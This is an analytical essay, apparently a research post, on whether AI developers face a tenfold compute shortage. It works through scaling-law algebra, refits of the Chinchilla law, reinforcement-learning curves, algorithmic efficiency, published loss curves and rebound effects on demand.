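Suppose that at the end of 2025 OpenAI wanted ten times the compute it had, at the going price, and that everyone else had exactly as much as they wanted. OpenAI would have needed another 15.7 million H100-equivalents. World demand would have been 31.7 million against a supply of 16 million, a ratio of 2. If only Anthropic had wanted ten times its compute, the ratio would have been 1.7. Even if all five developers in the table had wanted ten times as much, the ratio would have been only 4.4.

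For the whole world to be ten times short, the users of the other 60% of compute would also have to need far more than they have. Brockman and other AI executives know their own companies' shortages well, but they know much less about how many more chips Instagram's recommendation system could use.

A developer can also end its shortage by renting chips that another company already has. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone was equal to nearly a quarter of the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. The deal left the world's stock unchanged and SpaceXAI with less compute. Such deals soon make the shares in the table out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, more than in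 the whole of 2025.

A shortage can also have a legal cause. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI. American export controls prevent Chinese developers from buying many of the best chips at any price, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in about a third of the compute China has. A Chinese developer could be severely short of compute while American data centres had spare chips.

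### Idle chips and speed on paper

An unpowered chip in a warehouse should not count as supply. Buyers sometimes order chips before they can install them, to secure a place in the queue. Epoch AI argues that buyers can't keep doing this for long because it ties up too much money, and that steady growth in chip sales is a sign that most chips get installed. That reasoning is more reliable for past years than for the latest quarter.

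A chip that is powered on but idle is different, because its owner could put it to work immediately. Epoch AI counts chips as used if a developer has them available, and does not model how busy they are. If a developer's chips were busy 60% of the time, it could in principle do two-thirds more work without buying any. In practice some of that spare capacity is hard to use, because customers want answers during the working day and few will wait overnight. Low utilisation is therefore weak evidence against a shortage at peak hours, but fairly good evidence against a tenfold shortage around the clock.

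Busy chips also fall short of their rated speed. Epoch AI compared a theoretical model of inference with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese language model, on Nvidia chips. The chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed, which mostly limits how fast a model processes a request, and about 30% of their rated memory speed, which mostly limits how fast it generates the answer. Accounting for these shortfalls and a small fixed delay cut the estimated output of a rack of 72 GB200s from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. The tests covered only one model, and a frontier lab with its own software may do better or worse.

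On those numbers, a given amount of inference takes 1.6 times as many chips as the specifications suggest. The shortfall ratio needs correcting for this if demand was calculated from the number of operations a model needs, because the estimate of the chips required would otherwise be too low. Customers' requests for chips probably don't need the correction, since someone who asks to rent 1,000 H100s has presumably tried them and knows what they can do.

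## Deriving a compute requirement from a scaling law

In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told a conference in California that it was "time to build" more AI infrastructure. He showed a logarithmic chart of the compute behind leading AI models since 2012, with the line extended past 2030, according to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*. SiliconANGLE's *‘Kicking our butts’* (2025) quotes him as saying of scaling, "It just appears to keep going." He said "I don't think that's enough" about clusters the size of Meta's planned Hyperion, which may need up to 5 gigawatts. Neither outlet reports a figure for how much more he thought the world needed.

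OpenAI had made the same argument a year earlier, in a talk that ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Keynote on Building Scalable AI Infrastructure* (2024) describes. OpenAI said that results had improved every time it doubled the compute, and that the benefits had continued over eight orders of magnitude. It also said that the industry's training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2018. It concluded that the world needed more AI infrastructure than was being planned.

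Most of these premises are well supported. But the conclusion also depends on how much compute a better model takes, and on whether anyone would pay for it.

### The formula

A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and a lower loss is better. To calculate it, researchers take the probability the model gave to the correct token at each position in a text it hasn't seen, then average the negative logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 14%.

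In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that loss fell in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute. By that rule, ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. They expected the trend to flatten eventually, since no model can reach a loss of zero.

They also worked out how to count C. For each token, running a model takes about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations.

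Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the loss from the model being too small, and the last is the loss from training it on too little text. Together, those two terms are the reducible loss. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the researchers built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, so training it took about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

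With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters and to the small size of its models.

To find the lowest loss that a fixed amount of compute can buy, replace D with C/(6N):

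L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the model-size term but leaves less compute for text, which raises the data term. The loss is lowest where a small change in N makes no difference. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best split, then, the two terms stay in a fixed proportion as compute grows, so N^α grows in step with D^β. Since N times D must equal C/6, the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Putting this into A/N^α shows that the model-size term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term falls at the same rate, and so does their sum:

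L − E = K × C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where K is a constant

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) uses the same algebra to show why the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale. The two exponents are nearly equal, so model size and data grow at nearly the same rate, and the ratio stays around 20 tokens per parameter.

### How much compute a lower loss takes

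Hoffmann and colleagues published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, which give a combined exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or 0.1535. Ten times the compute therefore reduces the reducible loss to 10^−0.1535, or 70%, of its original value. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.1535), or about 91, times the compute.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues checked this fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from a chart in the original paper. They found that the original team's fitting program had stopped before it reached the best answer, and that rounding the exponents had made the fit even worse. Their own fit to the same experiments has exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which means that halving the reducible loss takes only 49 times the compute.

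| Fit | α | β | Cut in reducible loss from 10× compute | Compute to halve reducible loss | Operations for a loss of 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% | 91× | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
| The same, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 30% | 88× | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 34% | 49× | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Halving the reducible loss takes almost twice as much compute under the original fit as under the refit. But reaching a specific loss of 1.90 takes about 20 times as much compute under the refit, because its floor, the lowest loss any model could achieve, is 1.82 instead of 1.69. A loss of 1.80 would take about 7 × 10²⁵ operations under the unrounded original, but it is below the refit's floor, so under the refit no amount of compute is enough.

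Yet the two fits nearly agree where there are data. At 3 × 10²¹ operations, the largest budget in Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments, the fits predict losses of 2.20 and 2.22.

The refit is probably the better of the two. It matches the data more closely and implies about 20 tokens per parameter, as the original team's other methods do. The original fit implies about 70. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to results from a different collection of text, set the two exponents equal, and got 0.353 for both, which makes the factor for halving 51. The refit is still uncertain. Raising both of its exponents by one standard error would make the factor about 40, and lowering both by the same amount would make it about 62.

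### From a law to a demand

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute. It translates into demand for compute only when someone chooses a target loss, decides how much reaching it is worth and can pay for the compute.

Ho's remark about 5-gigawatt clusters can be compared with a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI, which estimated that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030. A run at the top of that range would use 15,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and, by the refit, remove 82% of the reducible loss that remained at GPT-4's scale. Whether this is enough depends on what OpenAI wants the model to do. Ho may have been thinking of everyone's use of AI rather than a single training run, in which case a scaling law for training can't determine how much compute is needed.

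The value of a lower loss matters because each improvement costs more than the last. Suppose a developer's training run costs $1 billion and the refit holds. Spending $10 billion instead removes 34% of the reducible loss, at about $270 million extra per percentage point. Going from $10 billion to $100 billion removes another 22 points, at about $4 billion each, or 15 times as much.

If every point is worth the same to the developer, and it already buys as much compute as it wants at today's price, it would buy ten times as much only if the price fell to a fifteenth of that. Alternatively, the points could become more valuable, because a slightly better model might do a whole job that its predecessor kept getting wrong, and customers might pay far more for it. Anyone who argues for a shortage from scaling laws needs a reason beyond the laws themselves to expect this.

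*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Many developers train a smaller model on more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. By the refit, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 2.6 times as much text and 30% more training compute. It would then need half as many operations to process each token, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens of use. The training compute required therefore depends partly on how much customers will use the model.

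A training requirement also has to be compared with the world's supply. If roughly 39 million H100-equivalents are running at the end of 2026 and each sustains 400 trillion operations a second, they can do about 5 × 10²⁹ operations in a year. A run of 10²⁸ operations would take 2% of that. Epoch AI extrapolated that there would be about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. Even if developers trained all 30 in one year, with 10²⁷ operations each, the final runs would take only 6% of the world's capacity. Experiments and failed attempts could raise training's share to a quarter or more, since final runs are less than a quarter of research compute at the developers that have disclosed it. Training alone would create a tenfold shortage only if developers wanted about 5 × 10³⁰ operations a year, or 500 runs of 10²⁸.

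### Thirty times more for each GPT

In 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models cost 25 to 100 times as much to train as the one before, and he settled on 30 times. The table extends this to later models, multiplying his figure for GPT-4's operations by 30 for each generation.

| Model | Training cost | Operations | Share of the world's computers in 2024 |
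|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $100 million | 10²⁵ | 1/2,000 |
| GPT-5 | $2.5 billion | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1/70 |
| GPT-6 | $75 billion | 9 × 10²⁷ | 1/2 |
| GPT-7 | $2 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁹ | 15 times as many as existed |

The last figure compares a future model with the computers of 2024, so it should not be read as a shortfall ratio of 15. Alexander himself allowed for growth in the world's computing capacity, which reduced GPT-7's requirement from 15 times the total to about a third of it. He also called all his numbers very rough.

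The closest test of Alexander's GPT-5 forecast is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that it was probably an attempt to build GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of these ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that would be about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations, which is very close to Alexander's line. The cost would be about $400 million, a sixth of what he expected.

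The results disappointed many people. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI then released GPT-5, which very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5. On the old trend of a hundredfold increase per generation, GPT-5 would have taken about 10²⁷ operations.

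Epoch AI's explanation is that new methods of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, let OpenAI reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve what previously took $200 million and $2 million. An analyst who had derived OpenAI's needs from the old trend would have overstated the size of this training run by a factor of ten or more.

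However, OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. The size of the largest training run was a poor guide to overall demand because it could either overstate or understate it.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and scaling does seem to have resumed. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw conjectures from public hints that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and caught up from about March 2026. But GPT-6 can hardly have cost $75 billion, because renting all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 for a full year, at $1.95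 an hour for each H100-equivalent, would have cost about $30 billion.

Supply has grown faster than Alexander assumed. Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest data centre could do more than 20 such runs a month, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to do more than 225 a month by the end of 2027. Alexander's GPT-6, which needs 900 times as much compute as GPT-4, would take that site four months to train. His GPT-7, which nobody has trained, would need about 1.1 times all the AI chips likely to be running at the end of 2026 if it were trained over six months. This ratio of chips needed to chips available has fallen from 15 to about 1 in less than three years.

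Alexander made spending on the next model depend on how much the previous one achieved, a premise that shortage arguments tend to omit. He wrote that nobody would want to spend $75 billion on GPT-6 if GPT-5 turned out to be only a small improvement, but that $75 billion would seem cheap if GPT-5 transformed whole industries.

### Beyond the fitted range

A training run of 10²⁶ operations uses more than 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' fixed-compute experiments. Developers have since fitted scaling laws to larger runs of their own, but they still have to extrapolate to models they haven't built.

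Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how far such extrapolations can diverge. They took four published sets of training runs, including Meta's runs for Llama 3, and fitted the Chinchilla formula in the standard way. They also looked for other values of its five constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most extreme of these fits differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for the same loss.

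Part of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit, but better fitting doesn't remove the problem. In an artificial example, two fits within 1% of the best possible score still disagreed by a factor of 75. This is the widest disagreement the researchers could find, so a typical error should be smaller. Still, an analyst could make a tenfold shortfall derived from a scaling law appear or disappear by choosing another fit that matches the data equally well.

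Other recent work also finds that the formula gets less reliable further from the fitted range. In the *Skaling* (2026) comparisons that cover runs far outside that range, the formula's errors were three to seven times as large on those runs as inside the range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports the same pattern in Hoffmann and colleagues' data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a scaling law is a local empirical model, not a universal theorem. More compute has so far kept lowering the loss, and there is good reason to expect this to continue for a while, but the amount of compute needed to reach a particular loss is much less certain.

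The formula also assumes that developers never run out of fresh text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10²⁶ operations uses about 18 trillion tokens, and a run of 10²⁸ uses about 180 trillion. Alexander doubted that all the world's text, images and video would amount to 100 trillion tokens. Bengio and colleagues name data as one of the bottlenecks that could slow progress before 2030, and Epoch AI raised the same possibility in its analysis of GPT-5.

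A shortage of data would raise the compute needed for a given loss, because a developer would have to make up for the missing text with a larger model. But it would also make each extra chip less useful for pretraining, so a developer might buy fewer chips. Developers can use existing models to write new training text, which also takes compute. Epoch AI points out that it isn't clear whether that compute should count as part of the new model's training.

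### Lower loss and more useful models

Customers pay for what a model can do, and its pretraining loss is only a partial guide to that. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, as seems likely, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (150). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards its successes. A compute requirement based on pretraining loss would not distinguish GPT-4o from o3.

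The heads of research at the two largest labs both consider loss informative. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that progress in predicting text is central to understanding progress in AI. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic and the leader of the 2020 scaling study, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he notes that it doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows.

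Test scores measure ability more directly, but they have a maximum. Ho's talk included a chart of training compute against scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4 already scored about 90%, and some people think flaws in the test make scores much above 93.5% impossible. That leaves too little room for MMLU scores to show how much ten times the compute would improve a model.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

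Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of GB200 time studying it, mostly on mathematics problems. They found that an S-shaped curve fitted the share of problems solved better than a power law did:

gain = (highest possible gain) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^s)

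Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and s sets how steep the curve is. If s is 1, M achieves 50% of the possible gain, ten times as much compute achieves 91%, and a hundred times as much achieves 99%. The first tenfold increase therefore adds 41 percentage points and the second adds 8.

The ceiling depends on the method. Switching the model's final layer to more precise 32-bit calculations raised the highest achievable share of problems solved from 52% to 61%. The calculated compute requirement for a 60% score would therefore have been infinite before the change and finite after it.

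Within these limits, the curve predicts well. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. However, this extrapolates only by a factor of two, and the experiments were small. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per GB200, the 400,000 GPU-hours would take about ten hours on a cluster of 100,000 H100s.

Reinforcement learning has grown very quickly from a low base. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3. According to Epoch AI, most developers used to spend about a hundredth as much on post-training as on pretraining, and one estimate was that they could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would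 match pretraining after eight months, and another tenfold increase would then multiply the whole training budget by 5.5. Extending the early growth rate would therefore give an enormous compute requirement, but Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that such growth could continue for little more than a year.

It is also unclear how widely the gains from reinforcement learning apply. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. The researchers also found that their scaling curves were more reliable for some training problems and test subjects than for others. If each subject needs its own reinforcement learning, the total compute requirement could be large, but a curve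 fitted to mathematics can't show how large.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports similar evidence. On three of four measures, reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as other models. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, shows no acceleration. Epoch AI couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer reasoning, because developers introduced both at about the same time.

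A model that reasons for longer does more computation before it gives its final answer. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from longer reasoning in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model can also use extra compute simply by attempting a problem repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues found that a model solved 3.8% of the problems in a reasoning task called BoxNet with one attempt at each, and 34% with 1,024 attempts at each. Roughly a thousand times the compute therefore solved about nine times as many problems.

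If every attempt at every problem had had a 3.8% chance of success, 1,024 attempts would have solved almost all of the problems. The model's chance was evidently much lower on most of them, and further attempts would have helped little. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the single-attempt score to 9.9% and the score with 1,024 attempts to 51%. A developer runs that training once, whereas extra attempts use compute on every problem and help only if someone can tell which attempt is correct.

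Thinking time is hard to include in a compute requirement derived from training. Ten times the thinking time takes about ten times the compute per answer, but total compute also depends on how many answers customers will pay for.

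## Correcting the requirement for efficiency gains

A scaling law describes what happens when a developer adds compute and changes nothing else. Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, for example, describes training with the methods and text of 2022. Developers have since improved both, so a calculation based on it overstates the compute a new model needs. The error grows with every year between the experiments and the forecast.

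Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for the same result, usually a certain loss on a fixed text. To measure it, researchers train models of several sizes with the old and the new methods, fit a scaling law to each set, and compare the compute at which the two curves reach the same loss. If the old methods need 10²⁴ operations and the new ones need 4 × 10²³, efficiency has improved 2.5-fold.

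### How fast the requirement falls

Epoch AI estimated in 2024, using language models published from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year, though estimates ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

Suppose an analyst calculated that a model planned for 2026 would take 10²⁸ operations with the methods of 2024. At Epoch AI's central rate, the requirement halves three times in two years, to about 1.25 × 10²⁷. If the original requirement was ten times what was available, the corrected one would be 1.25 times the available compute. At the slow end of the range it would be about 3 times, and at the fast end developers would have almost three times as much compute as they needed.

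Newer comparisons give similar rates. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and texts from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. They scored the models on test questions because losses are hard to compare between models trained on different texts.

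These experiments used a ten-millionth of the compute of a frontier run, and the results may not carry over to that scale. Patel and Han suspect that carefully filtered text matters less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from poor text too. Other improvements help more at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

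Some developers are much further ahead than the average rate suggests. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that the company, which builds coding models, matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading freely downloadable Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the compute. The training run cost about $500,000. An analyst who estimated Magic's compute needs from DeepSeek's methods would have overstated them 50-fold.

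The size of this gain depends on the text used to measure it. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, Magic's methods were 120 times as efficient on computer science papers but 21 times as efficient on mathematics papers. Magic also chose its training text to favour coding and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport, so a developer of a general chatbot would probably save less. Magic cites smaller gains of 2.5-fold for Kimi K3 and 3.3-fold for Meta's Muse Spark, both measured against Kimi K2, a Chinese model from July 2025. Both models came out within about a year of Kimi K2, so these gains are close to Epoch AI's central rate.

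### OpenAI's pretraining loss since 2022

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

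GPT-4o's loss on this code was about 0.90. If the loss was still close to 0.90 in February 2026 and keeps falling at the new rate, it will reach 0.70 in about May 2027. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70.

The acceleration may be partly an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the AI blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens. The new method generally produces fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates its early progress and exaggerates the later acceleration. The set of code is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's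 method of measurement produced the curve's shape. The post doubts Ord's explanation but doesn't rule it out.

A rough calculation suggests that the slow years are what needs explaining. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, and at Epoch AI's central rate efficiency adds a factor of 2.8. Together they should have the effect of 14 times the compute. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' version of the scaling law, that removes about 38% of the reducible loss in a year. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the lowest achievable loss for this code, but it must be below 0.68 if Pachocki expects models to reach that level. Starting from 0.90, the loss should then fall by between 0.08 and 0.34 in the first year. The recent fall of 0.156 is within that range, but the earlier 0.022 is far below it. The range is approximate because the exponents come from ordinary text rather than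 code.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The chart shows loss by date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same data plotted against training compute, which would show how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from larger training runs. Without that plot, the improvement has at least four possible explanations, with different implications for compute demand.

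**New methods.** If OpenAI has found better ways to train, reaching a given loss now takes less compute, and requirements based on older models are too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took much less. They include models that advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

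backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. But at 400 trillion operations a second each, the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half days. Final training runs of that size therefore can't be the main reason Anthropic needs so much compute.

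**AI-assisted research.** AI may be helping researchers find better methods faster. If so, efficiency could improve faster than in the past, and a forecast that assumes the old rate would overstate future requirements. McCandlish expects AI to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much bigger. According to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026), extra AI labour has already made progress about twice as fast, and a shortage of compute for experiments hasn't prevented this. Davidson thinks such a shortage could still become a bottleneck. If it does, developers will want more chips for experiments even as each training run gets more efficient.

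The evidence for this explanation is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually broad access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread the blogger began in 2024) gives a reason to doubt that AI-assisted research was already speeding up progress by late 2025. Capability scores began rising about twice as fast at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents weren't good enough in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration, which most people attribute to large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have made the same change a year later. This argument concerns capability scores, so it can't explain a fall in pretraining loss.

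The improvement may have come from OpenAI training much larger models. Its computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, so it had plenty of chips for this. If larger training runs explain most of the improvement, efficiency has not improved unusually fast, and the requirement needs no extra correction. The loss will then keep falling at this rate only if training runs keep growing.

The commenter gw argues that several of these things happened at once because OpenAI had fallen behind and was catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems in about March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it already had for several larger runs. Five or six months passed between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2. A very large training run takes three or four months, by outside estimates, so there was enough time. gw treats this as the default explanation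 and thinks METR should have included it.

Other evidence is consistent with this. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. Its loss was about the same as that of GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older, so most of the improvement must have come after GPT-5.5. Don't Worry About the Vase also finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

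Catching up is probably the largest part of the explanation, because it accounts for the slow years as well as the fast one. If so, the faster decline includes a one-time recovery, and the pace should settle between the slow and fast rates. Averaged over the four years since late 2022, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 a year. Assuming that efficiency will keep improving seven times as fast as before would greatly underestimate future compute requirements, while relying on the slow years would overestimate them.

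### Anthropic's curve and capability scores

On 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the curve runs from the first Claude model to the company's latest internal models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, so Anthropic's progress in pretraining was uneven too.

We can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights, because each company used its own text and tokens. As Davidmanheim explains, Anthropic splits each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 3. If one treats the word as a single token and the other splits it in two, their losses per token are 3 and 1.5. Magic avoids this problem by dividing the loss by the length of the text in bytes.

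Even if loss could be compared between models, it would leave out much of what makes them useful. The table gives losses and test scores reported by Faisal for four OpenAI models. The scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
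| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Better pretraining raised GPT-4.5's score 10 points above GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning helped o3 gain 22 points over GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. An analyst who assumed that only pretraining could raise the score from GPT-4o's 127 to o3's 149 would have calculated that this required more than two improvements the size of GPT-4.5's, each more expensive than the last. Kaplan concludes that a model with low loss is guaranteed a certain level of ability, but one with high loss may still exceed that level.

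The reverse also seems true, since OpenAI's sudden improvement in loss hasn't produced an equally sudden change in capability scores. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR proposed on 5 December to explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which the loss doesn't measure. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean that the compute needed for a given ability is falling seven times as fast.

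Reinforcement learning can also shift compute from training to use. A reasoning model like o3 may need much less pretraining but more compute for each request.

### Falling prices per token

Efficiency gains reach customers as lower prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million tokens of input and $60 per million tokens of output when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By August 2024 it offered GPT-4o, a more capable model, at $2.50 and $10. The price of input fell twelvefold in those 17 months and the price of output sixfold, or about 5.8-fold and 3.5-fold a year. The performance per dollar of AI chips barely improved until mid-2024, so most of this decline must have come from smaller models, better software or lower profit margins.

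Supply measured in H100-equivalents already includes the improvement in newer chips. If an analyst calculates demand from prices that fell partly because of those chips, they have to subtract the hardware's share of the price drop before treating the rest as an efficiency gain, or they will count the same improvement twice.

The price per token also differs from the price per task, because models vary in how many tokens they use. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5 uses far fewer tokens than GPT-5.4 for the same work in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If a new model used half as many tokens and cost twice as much per token, the customer would pay the same for each task. A reasoning model can have a low price per token but a high price per answer.

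### When efficiency raises demand

People who expect a shortage often reply that efficiency makes it worse, because cheaper AI attracts so much more use. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in 1865. More efficient steam engines had made steam power cheaper, and Britain burned more coal as a result. Economists call any increase in use that follows from an efficiency gain a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox if the increase is large enough to raise total consumption of the resource.

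Whether it happens depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose new methods divide the compute needed for each task by e, while the price of compute stays the same. If the price of a task falls by the same factor, customers carry out e^elasticity times as many tasks. Each task takes 1/e as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of:

e^elasticity ÷ e = e^(elasticity − 1)

The table applies this to a tenfold efficiency gain.

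| Elasticity | Growth in use | Total compute compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2× | 0.32× |
| 0.8 | 6.3× | 0.63× |
| 1.0 | 10× | 1.0× |
| 1.2 | 16× | 1.6× |
| 2.0 | 100× | 10× |

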